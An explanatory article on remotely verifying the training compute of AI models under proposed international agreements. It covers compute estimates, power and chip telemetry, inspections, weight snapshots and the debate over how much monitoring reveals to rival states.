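# Remote verification of AI training compute and the thresholds that trigger inspection

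## What has to be verified, and which signals are available

Remote verification of AI training compute means using instruments and records, without an inspector on site, to find out how much computation an organisation has used to train an AI model. Governments would need it if they agreed to cap very large training runs or to allow them only under conditions. Such international agreements are still proposals, and the methods for verifying compliance are at an early stage.

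In remote verification, an operator runs the chips and wants to show that it has kept the rules, and a verifier checks this without relying on what the operator says. The verifier can be a regulator checking a company or one state checking another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for such a system, assumes that the operator will break a rule only if it can still look compliant afterwards.

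Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two violations to look for: a training run that the agreement does not allow, and a data centre that it does not allow. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator submits a declaration of what work its chips are doing. The verifier must establish that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that the operator has no clusters it failed to declare (undeclared sites). An operator who wants to cheat will target whichever of these four checks is weakest. Baker and colleagues cover only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Shavit also leaves out small runs, because policing them would mean monitoring people's own computers.

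Telemetry means readings that instruments collect automatically, with no inspector present. It helps most with checking whether known chips were also used for undeclared work, but a meter in a declared building can't help inspectors find an undeclared one.

### Training, inference and why compute is the yardstick

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each batch of tokens, the chips compute the model's predictions (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), and update the parameters. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, which involves only forward passes and leaves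 the parameters unchanged.

In training, all the chips work on one model and must pool their results before the next step can begin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power use therefore rises during computation and falls during communication, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. According to the paper, inference has no such shared cycle because requests join and leave the batch at every step, but this account is based on a simulation, not on measurements from a data centre. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) confirms that the training pattern occurs in practice, reporting that tens of thousands of chips raised or lowered their power together, with swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre.

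Many proposed rules would restrict training above some size and leave inference unrestricted. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that such proposals assume someone can distinguish training from inference.

The quantity to be verified is a training run's compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying 3.5 by 7.1. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

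Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a metric mostly on practical grounds. It tends to rise with a model's capabilities. It is also easy to calculate, the developer can estimate it before the run begins, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests address the underlying concern more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is physical. It requires large facilities and chips that a state can withhold, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

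*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that FLOP are an insufficient measure of capability, because some training methods keep a model's performance while cutting the number of operations. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute an imperfect proxy and would use it only as an "initial filter" to pick out models worth a closer look. The objection bears on whether a compute limit should exist and where to set it, but a verifier only has to determine whether an operator stayed within the limit.

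### Two ways to count, and a worked example

There are two standard ways to estimate the compute of a run, and the European Commission lets developers use either, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, because the chips must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. By this formula, training a model with one trillion active parameters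 reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula gives a good estimate in a real case. Meta's scaling analysis in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula multiplies the product of those two numbers by six, which gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5% too high.

The other method starts from the hardware:

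training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to the research group's database of models, puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%. Epoch prefers to calculate compute from the model's parameters and training tokens when it has them, because the hardware method needs a guess at utilisation. A verifier who distrusts the operator may have only the operator's statement for those software details, while chips and running time leave traces that others can measure.

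Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip that was the usual choice for large runs in 2024. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A footnote to the NVIDIA datasheet halves that figure for calculations that cannot skip over zeros, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. (Anyone who misses the footnote will be wrong by a factor of two.) Meta measured between 380 and 430 trillion per chip while training Llama 3, or 38–43% utilisation. With a round 4 × 10^14 per chip:

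100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The length of the run depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation it takes 39 days, and at 50% it takes 23. On 16,384 chips, the most Meta used for Llama 3, it would take nearly six months. The number format also matters, because NVIDIA rates the H100 as twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the usual method counts operations in both formats equally.

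An agreement also has to define which computation counts as part of a training run. The EU's AI Act counts both the main stage of training and fine-tuning, the later refinement of the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main stage, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute and, in the largest case they knew of in 2024, about 14%.

As for power, each H100 draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, which is 1.82 times the draw of the chips alone, and Epoch AI adds another 8% for cooling and other losses in the building. For 100,000 chips:

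100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 138 megawatts

Over 29 days that comes to about 96 gigawatt-hours. Both figures are somewhat high because they assume the equipment runs at its maximum rating throughout. Even so, the electricity supplier would notice a load this large. Estimating FLOP from electricity use is harder, because a power meter alone does not show which operations the chips performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) works through this problem in detail.

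The formulas also give the length of a training step. This varies between runs, and so does the rhythm a monitor looks for. Llama 3 processed 16 million tokens per step for most of its training, which would take roughly six seconds on 16,384 chips. One cycle every six seconds is much slower than the 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, though exchanges between chips within a step may produce faster ripples.

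### Where a signal can be read

There are five places to take a reading.

- The chip has built-in counters for its own power, temperature, memory use and utilisation, which software can read about once a second.
- On the cable that supplies the chip, a clamp-on probe can follow the current in fine detail; Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took about 200,000 samples a second from a single chip.
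- On the network between chips, a tap can copy the data they exchange, so that the verifier can compare it with the declaration.
- At the building's power feed, a meter records the sum of everything behind it, at perhaps ten samples a second.
- The cloud provider's records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, since providers bill by the hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that the provider can easily add up the FLOP from that.

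More detailed signals tend to be less independent of the operator. The chip's counters are the most convenient source, but also the most exposed to the operator, who controls the software that reads them. An off-chip probe or meter can belong to the verifier, so that the operator has no say in what it records. But the further the instrument is from the chip, the harder its readings are to tell apart. Kimpson and colleagues group network taps with the channels that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, whereas Baker and colleagues have in mind devices that both sides have examined beforehand. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing machines can confirm energy use and communication patterns over time, but not what the computation was.

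### Compute threshold, alarm threshold, inspection trigger

Discussions of this subject often run together three things that different people decide for different reasons.

The compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a rule begins to apply, for instance 10^26 FLOP. Legislators or treaty negotiators set it based on which models they think deserve attention. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so a threshold at that level would by then cover more than a few exceptional runs.

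The alarm threshold is the signal strength above which a monitor flags activity as suspicious. Engineers choose it, in the units their detector uses. Kimpson's detector scores each five-second stretch of current by how little it resembles the declared work. He set the threshold so that 5% of the stretches in a separate recording of declared work scored above it. The detector raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

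The inspection trigger is the evidence or vote that entitles the verifier to a visit. The parties define it in their agreement. An alarm may contribute to the trigger, but the agreement could instead let the verifier only ask a question after an alarm.

A properly declared, licensed run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP crosses the compute threshold but should not set off an alarm. An alarm can also be correct when a run is far below the usual compute thresholds. The shortest episodes of hidden training that Kimpson's monitor detected lasted 5.1 seconds on one chip. Even at an H100's full rated speed, that is about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, some twenty billion times less than 10^26.

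Whether an alarm is correct depends on what the chips were doing at the time, which gives four cases. The table illustrates them with a result from Kimpson and colleagues, scaled to 1,000 five-minute observations of each kind. The result is based on simulated power readings from an operator who made no attempt to hide.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training is running | Detection (960) | Miss (40) |
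| Only permitted work is running | False alarm (10) | Correctly no alarm (990) |

The detection rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, and a monitor that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

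Some papers report false alarms per hour instead, and the choice of unit can make a meter seem much more or less reliable. A single meter that takes a reading every five minutes makes 288 observations a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per observation would produce about three false alarms a day at an entirely honest data centre.

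## Four views of what remote monitoring can do

Researchers who agree on which signals exist still disagree about how much a verifier can do with them. Some think the chips' own counters are nearly good enough and only need protection from tampering. Others trust only instruments that the verifier owns. A third group would rely first on inspectors and chip tracking, and use readings to supplement them. Sceptics doubt that states will accept monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival, since it would also expose their secrets.

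These positions overlap, and some researchers have ties to more than one. Robi Rahman, who argues for chip counters, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have also drafted a treaty that relies on inspectors. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and three colleagues proposed six layers of verification, and Baker and Kulp have each since co-written research on sensors that the verifier owns. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is cheating, because a company that rents chips by the hour can hide less than a state that owns the chips, writes their software and employs the guards.

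### Chip counters, once protected

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* argues for using equipment that is already in place. Besides the counters already described, every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 reports its clock speeds and the traffic to and from the server, for a total of nine readings. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the chip, whereas more detailed profiling tools do, and one rival method made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine counters also reveal nothing directly about a model's parameters, training data or code, so a company has less reason to object to them.

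The argument relies on training using about three times as much energy per token as inference, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that an operator can shift this energy use or train less, but can't remove it without giving up the updates that make the work training. This holds for equal numbers of tokens, but the counters don't record how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip that serves three times as many tokens can use as much energy as one that trains. Energy use alone therefore can't distinguish training from inference, and the classifier also uses variation in power and memory use over time.

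Who controls the machine determines what a verifier would have to install. A cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the hardware and the software underneath, so the provider can read the counters without trusting the customer. Rahman and Tajdari draw on Lennart Heim and co-authors, who in 2024 described cloud providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". A customer might divide a run among several providers so that each sees only a small job. Pooled records could reveal this, but only if every provider can recognise training on its own machines, which is what the classifier is for. Relying on the data centre's owner to keep records is much less useful when that owner is the developer under suspicion.

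For that case, Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the counters would need:

- The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the operator can't alter.
- The hardware must sign each reading with its own key and show that the reading is fresh, so that nobody can substitute an old recording.
- The machine must refuse to run any version of the monitoring program that the verifier has not approved. Otherwise the operator could install one that labels everything as inference.

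They argue that with these in place, the defender has the advantage. Their classifier was right about 98% of the time across all their workloads, and they treat this as a lower bound because a monitor with access to more signals should do at least as well. The classifier also outputs a probability, so a regulator looking for secret training could set a low alarm threshold, while a cloud provider that wants to avoid accusing its customers could set a higher one.

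They concede that everything depends on the protections, and that an operator who had studied the classifier evaded detection more than half the time in the hardest case. But they think the research problem has moved from recognising training to building secure hardware. That is a large step to leave to others, since according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, neither tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters nor monitoring software that can prove its own integrity exists yet.

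A more ambitious version would replace the counters with a fuller record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processors would issue "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how, so a verifier could trace how a model was trained. A verifier could learn much more from these receipts than from nine counters, but both sides would have to trust a much more complicated device.

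### Instruments the verifier owns

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reject relying on the counters alone as evidence. The operator could invent the readings or replay those of a permitted job, and a better classifier would not help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* raises similar doubts about several other methods. Cryptographic proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and some tests run on chips that the verifier distrusts. A physical instrument that the verifier owns avoids both problems.

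Gargiulo and Kulp would clamp a current probe around the cables that power each chip. The verifier would get one signal instead of nine, but would sample it ten million times a second instead of once. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that agreements will often allow such close access, and would instead put a slower meter on the power input to a rack or a whole building.

Either instrument becomes more useful if the operator must declare its work. Without declarations, the monitor has to recognise training, and its designers have to guess how operators will disguise it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that the verifier instead record what each declared workload looks like and flag anything that differs. Kimpson later tested this approach on a single chip. The verifier can build such a monitor without examples of forbidden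 work, and cheating is harder because hidden training must resemble one particular workload.

An alarm from such a monitor indicates undeclared work, which may be harmless and is not necessarily training. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

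He borrows another comparison from proposals for inspecting nuclear warheads. Inspectors can check a warhead against a reference item, called a template, but they first have to establish that the template is genuine. Recordings of declared work have the same weakness. If they include hidden training, the monitor can stop detecting such training while appearing to work normally, so the verifier has to be present when they are made. The verifier should also occasionally run some training deliberately to check that it still triggers the alarm.

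A power meter can't show that the declared work took place. The verifier can check this through re-execution, which means running the work again on trusted hardware and comparing the results. Re-execution also shows how much energy the work should have needed, which leaves less room for unexplained computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, and that re-execution adds little to them unless the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, which nobody has a deployable method for establishing.

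In theory, operators could allow re-execution without handing over their code and data, which are among their most valuable secrets. A tap on the network between servers would send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the operator to the data without revealing them. The verifier would later pick some of these hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility. There, machines belonging to each side would repeat the work and report only whether it matches. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each runs its own and they compare the results.

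Random checks make this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *n* checks all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the probability that every check comes back clean is about 0.05. After 300 clean checks, a verifier can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion. The calculation covers only what the tap recorded, and assumes that checking a false record would always expose it.

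In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also make pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification is. They look for ways to confirm claims about a computation while keeping its contents confidential. They argue that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can verify it, so funding these tools now could give governments more possible agreements later.

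This approach is only partly remote. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their probe would require physical access to the chips, protection against tampering with the probe, and probably a continuous presence on site. The evidence is also narrow. Both studies of current probes used a single chip, and the study of building-level meters used simulated data. Kimpson did not test how recording declared work scales when an operator serves many models to many customers, as every large operator does.

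### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, to avoid depending on any one type of evidence. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle confirm, on its own, that the declared work took place and was permitted, that declared chips did nothing else, and that no large cluster is missing from the declarations.

Three of the layers use hardware. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, which could keep trustworthy logs. These features include secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets an approved program examine encrypted data and report a result without revealing the data. Another layer uses network taps. The third uses analogue sensors, such as power meters, to estimate the total computation, while re-running the declared computation confirms that part of the total. On-chip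 features offer the clearest view of what chips are doing, but both sides would have to trust the suppliers and might need to replace chips that are not secure enough. Taps and sensors can be added to chips already in use.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations, inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies, and national intelligence agencies would continue their current work. All three have long precedents and need little or no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because a violation might need only a few loyal people.

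Combining layers makes a violation less likely to escape detection. If three layers each have an even chance of catching a violation and fail independently, only one violation in eight escapes all three. But Baker and colleagues call their layers only "largely" independent. The taps and the analogue sensors both depend on clusters that the two sides trust to analyse confidential data, so a flaw in the security of those clusters could disable both layers at once. More than one violation in eight would then escape.

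This proposal falls between relying on the verifier's own sensors and relying on inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect instruments to play a major role eventually, but they also expect operators to be able to circumvent all three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people. The researchers say they found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified. That hopeful conclusion rests on published research and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has built the full system or tested it against a determined opponent.

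They also want limits on the verifier, since a system for watching the world's largest computers could itself concentrate power. For example, several parties would have to approve before anyone used a monitoring device to shut chips down.

### Inspectors and chip tracking first

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of verification methods still need years of research before they would work against a well-resourced state determined to cheat. They are still optimistic, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

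One view is that monitors should track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites work together as one. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. Later chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But this works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

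Inspectors can count and guard chips, but they can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by standing beside it. Scher and Thiergart therefore turn to compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it, partly by rerunning recorded work. Both parties then work out whether the remaining unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

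The standard this sets is a high one. Take the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the worked example above, running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. If the verifier accounts for 99% of its work over a year, the remaining 1% still amounts to

1,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but far above some of the limits MIRI has proposed, so whether 99% is good enough depends on the limit the treaty sets.

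Another method would restrict what chips can do, so that the verifier has less to interpret. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than generating text for users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not have to see the code.

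Telemetry plays a secondary part in Scher and Thiergart's 2024 view. They thought that identifying workloads from power use would probably be difficult against a state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. They were more hopeful about secure processors attached to chips, and estimated that one version could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing.

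MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out the approach in full. Scher and colleagues believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the maximum.

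Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips inside these facilities. On-chip monitoring would be added once engineers had made it tamper-resistant, and would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. To find unreported chips, the coalition would use sales records, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a state has not declared.

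The 16-chip limit fits the upper threshold better than the lower one. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 18 days to reach 10^22. An unmonitored group of chips within the limit could therefore carry out a run that needs approval under the treaty, and the verifier would have to learn of it by some other means.

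The drawback of the whole scheme is that it is intrusive. Scher and Thiergart say it needs substantial political will, which Scher and colleagues concede does not exist at present. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to build superintelligence much worse, but a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to do the same.

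Putting inspectors first differs less in practice from relying on the verifier's own sensors than it seems to, because both approaches use people and equipment. Someone has to install and guard a probe on a chip's power cable, and inspectors in a server hall need something like that probe. The two sides disagree mainly about which should come first, and about what an agreement could safely rely on if governments wanted one next year.

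### What reassurance gives away

Sceptics see the information that monitoring reveals as the main obstacle. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes this case in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. He starts from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state will restrain itself only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but giving a rival the access it needs to check can also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis.

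The monitoring state needs a minimum amount of information to believe that the host is complying, while the host will tolerate revealing only a maximum amount before it fears for its security. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two can't agree, even when both would prefer an agreement to a race. Better sensors can narrow this gap by detecting violations from less revealing data, but they may widen it if they reveal more about everything. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that when new technology, including small satellites and AI, improves both monitoring and espionage, it provides transparency but reduces security.

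The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley draws on two properties from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in legitimate activity. Inspectors need only a little information when the uses are easy to distinguish, but when a technology is highly integrated, they can't avoid seeing much that is unrelated to any violation.

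States have verified limits on missiles, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. This is partly because a missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its factory may hold many trade secrets. Daley notes that ordinary political disputes also blocked a verification system for the convention.

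A big AI training cluster is visible because it is an industrial installation that draws a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But it might also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military, so a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do secret work.

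Technical research supports this worry. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that most earlier research on physical traces of computation consisted of attacks. Researchers have used these traces to recover the designs and parameters of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. Someone with access to a probe that can recognise training might misuse it to extract this kind of information. Rahman and Tajdari's counters are far coarser and less open to this objection, but a year of second-by-second power readings would still show when a laboratory is busy and how often its machines break down.

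Daley adds that as software gets better at spotting a prohibited run, it also gets better at extracting secrets from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The host also has to consider what future systems might find in data that the verifier has stored.

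Daley expects this to set off a loop. The host fears exposure and restricts access, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting it requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the host's fear of exposure. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in 1963 over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. Daley thinks AI speeds up this loop on both sides, because it improves espionage and makes the agreed limits go out of date faster.

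As a remedy, he proposes "filterability", a rule that a monitoring channel must use technical and institutional means to separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal. The host could check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they were not looking for. Before states adopted a method, experts would test how much information it leaked, including after repeated queries and in combination with other data.

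Filterability would let engineers measure the problem the sceptics raise. It calls for designs like the sealed computing environment described above, which releases only whether the results match. Baker and colleagues would likewise let only a small amount of information leave the hardware that runs their compliance tests. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states can sometimes accept a good deal of exposure.

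Daley hopes only that his remedy will slow the loop. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he acknowledges that whether the remedy would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state "remains conjecture". He also acknowledges that it could not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Daley's loop is a conjecture, supported by history and plausible reasoning but not by any measurement of how much a given sensor leaks. The argument is strongest against methods that need access to code or detailed chip activity. It is weaker against a meter on a building's power supply, because the electricity company may already know the main secret the meter would reveal. Daley does not oppose monitoring. He describes a possible agreement between the United States and China in which both declare large runs in advance,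 operators keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body can request access when the evidence looks wrong.

### Where the views part

Much of this debate draws on a comparison with nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used the record of three types of nuclear agreement to judge how hard AI treaties would be to verify. Daley accepts the comparison for methods but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could gain a permanent lead, but the leader in an AI race might hope for a lasting advantage and see no reason to warn its rival.

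The table sets out where the four views differ on this and six other questions.

| Question | Protected chip counters | Verifier-owned sensors | Inspectors and chip tracking | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which readings can a verifier trust? | The chip's own, once hardware protects and signs them | Only those from instruments it controls | What inspectors see and count; on-chip readings later | The host must also be able to check what the verifier collects |
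| Can it establish the amount of compute? | The classifier does not try to; it identifies training | Weakly from power alone, better with declarations and re-execution | By counting chips and accounting for their hours | Perhaps, but the same figures reveal a country's capacity |
| Can it identify the kind of work? | Yes, from the physical effects of training | Yes, best by comparison with recordings of declared work | With difficulty against a state, so limit what chips can do | The closer the look, the more it exposes |
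| How would it find hidden sites? | Counters can't; this needs chip registries and location checks | Sensors can't; they cover only known sites | Chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | By other means; this is a separate problem from spotting disguised work |
| Where should the alarm threshold be? | Low for a regulator, higher for a cloud provider | At a level set on recordings of declared work | Unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a violation | Wherever politicians agree, within technical limits |
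| Does the nuclear comparison fit? | It plays little part in the argument | Yes, for warhead templates and safeguards anomalies | Yes, as a source of precedents | For methods, but not for strategy |
| What may the verifier do after an alarm? | The regulator or cloud provider decides | Investigate, without presuming a violation | Use the access it already has, and demand visits elsewhere | Request managed access, with consequences agreed in advance |

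## Can readings from the operator's own chips, networks and cloud records be trusted?

The four views first disagree about whether to trust readings that reach the verifier through equipment the operator controls. A sensor on the chip measures something, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) reports the measurement, a program on the server collects it, and a network carries it out of the building. An operator who owns the building can interfere at every stage. Billing records and company logs depend on less equipment, but they can be trusted only if whoever keeps them is honest.

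### Snapshots of the model itself

Shavit's 2023 design would record part of the model itself, whereas counters record side effects of computation, such as heat and power draw. At random moments, each chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the model parameters in its memory. The operator would store the copy, called a weight snapshot, and the firmware would keep a hash of it. The timing would be random because an operator who could predict it could make sure that the chip's memory held something harmless at that moment.

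Training changes the parameters at every step, so a snapshot is almost certain to match only one point in one run. But the hash doesn't identify the run or show how large it had become, so the operator must supply a training transcript for each snapshot: the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the full model saved during the run. The verifier chooses a few stretches between saved copies, repeats the training, and checks that each result is close to the next copy. This happens on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which reports only whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run followed the rules.

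An operator might try to cheat by stopping its chips from logging. Shavit would have each chip accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, but someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He relies instead on physical inspection, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. An inspector would check a chip's serial number, log and physical condition. Operators who don't want visitors could ship the servers to a neutral site. Either way, the design is only partly remote, and its practicality depends on how many chips the inspectors have to examine.

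### Why a few chips are enough

Suppose a run uses a share *r* of the operator's chips, and each chip makes *f* snapshots a day on average. Because the snapshots come at random, the probability that a chip has made none after *t* days is *e*^(−*ft*). A chip picked at random then holds evidence of the run with probability

*q* = *r* × (1 − *e*^(−*ft*))

and the probability that at least one of *n* inspected chips holds evidence is

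1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Take an operator with 100,000 H100s and a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what Shavit's sources projected for an efficiently trained model with a trillion parameters. He assumes that each chip delivers a full 10^15 FLOP per second. This assumption favours the operator, since a run on faster chips needs fewer of them and is harder to find. Finishing in 30 days would still take about 49,000 chips, so *r* is 0.49. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have made at least one by the end, and *q* is about 0.47. Inspecting four chips gives

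1 − 0.53^4 ≈ 0.92

The operator could use fewer chips for longer. About 4,030 chips could finish the same run in a year, and a randomly chosen chip would then have less than a 4% chance of holding evidence. But the verifier draws a new sample every month, so sampling four chips a month would catch the run about 85% of the time, and five a month about 90%.

A snapshot from before the run passed the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so the calculation counts only computation beyond the limit. If the limit were 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, these detection rates would apply to a run that reached twice that amount. To address this, Shavit proposes setting the detection target at half the limit.

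The method also requires more inspections to catch smaller runs. To catch one the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) among the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year, or roughly a quarter of them. To catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, Shavit estimated that 232,000 chip inspections a year would be needed, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would take 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

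The sampling works well for very large runs if the verifier has a complete list of chips. The transcripts are the weak part of the design. Shavit adapts them from Proof-of-Learning, a method for proving that one has trained a particular model, and other researchers have since forged transcripts that passed its original checks. Forgery is even harder to prevent in Shavit's case, because the operator knows the true transcript and might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the original run.

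Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. He leaves a provably secure method to future work.

Repeating the training is also inexact, because small numerical differences between machines make two copies of the same run diverge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this problem because the main alternative to repeating the training, a mathematical proof that it took place, is difficult to scale.

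Shavit also acknowledges that firmware can't readily tell a neural network from a climate model, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging until someone finds a way to distinguish the two. His guarantee covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

### The three protections for counters

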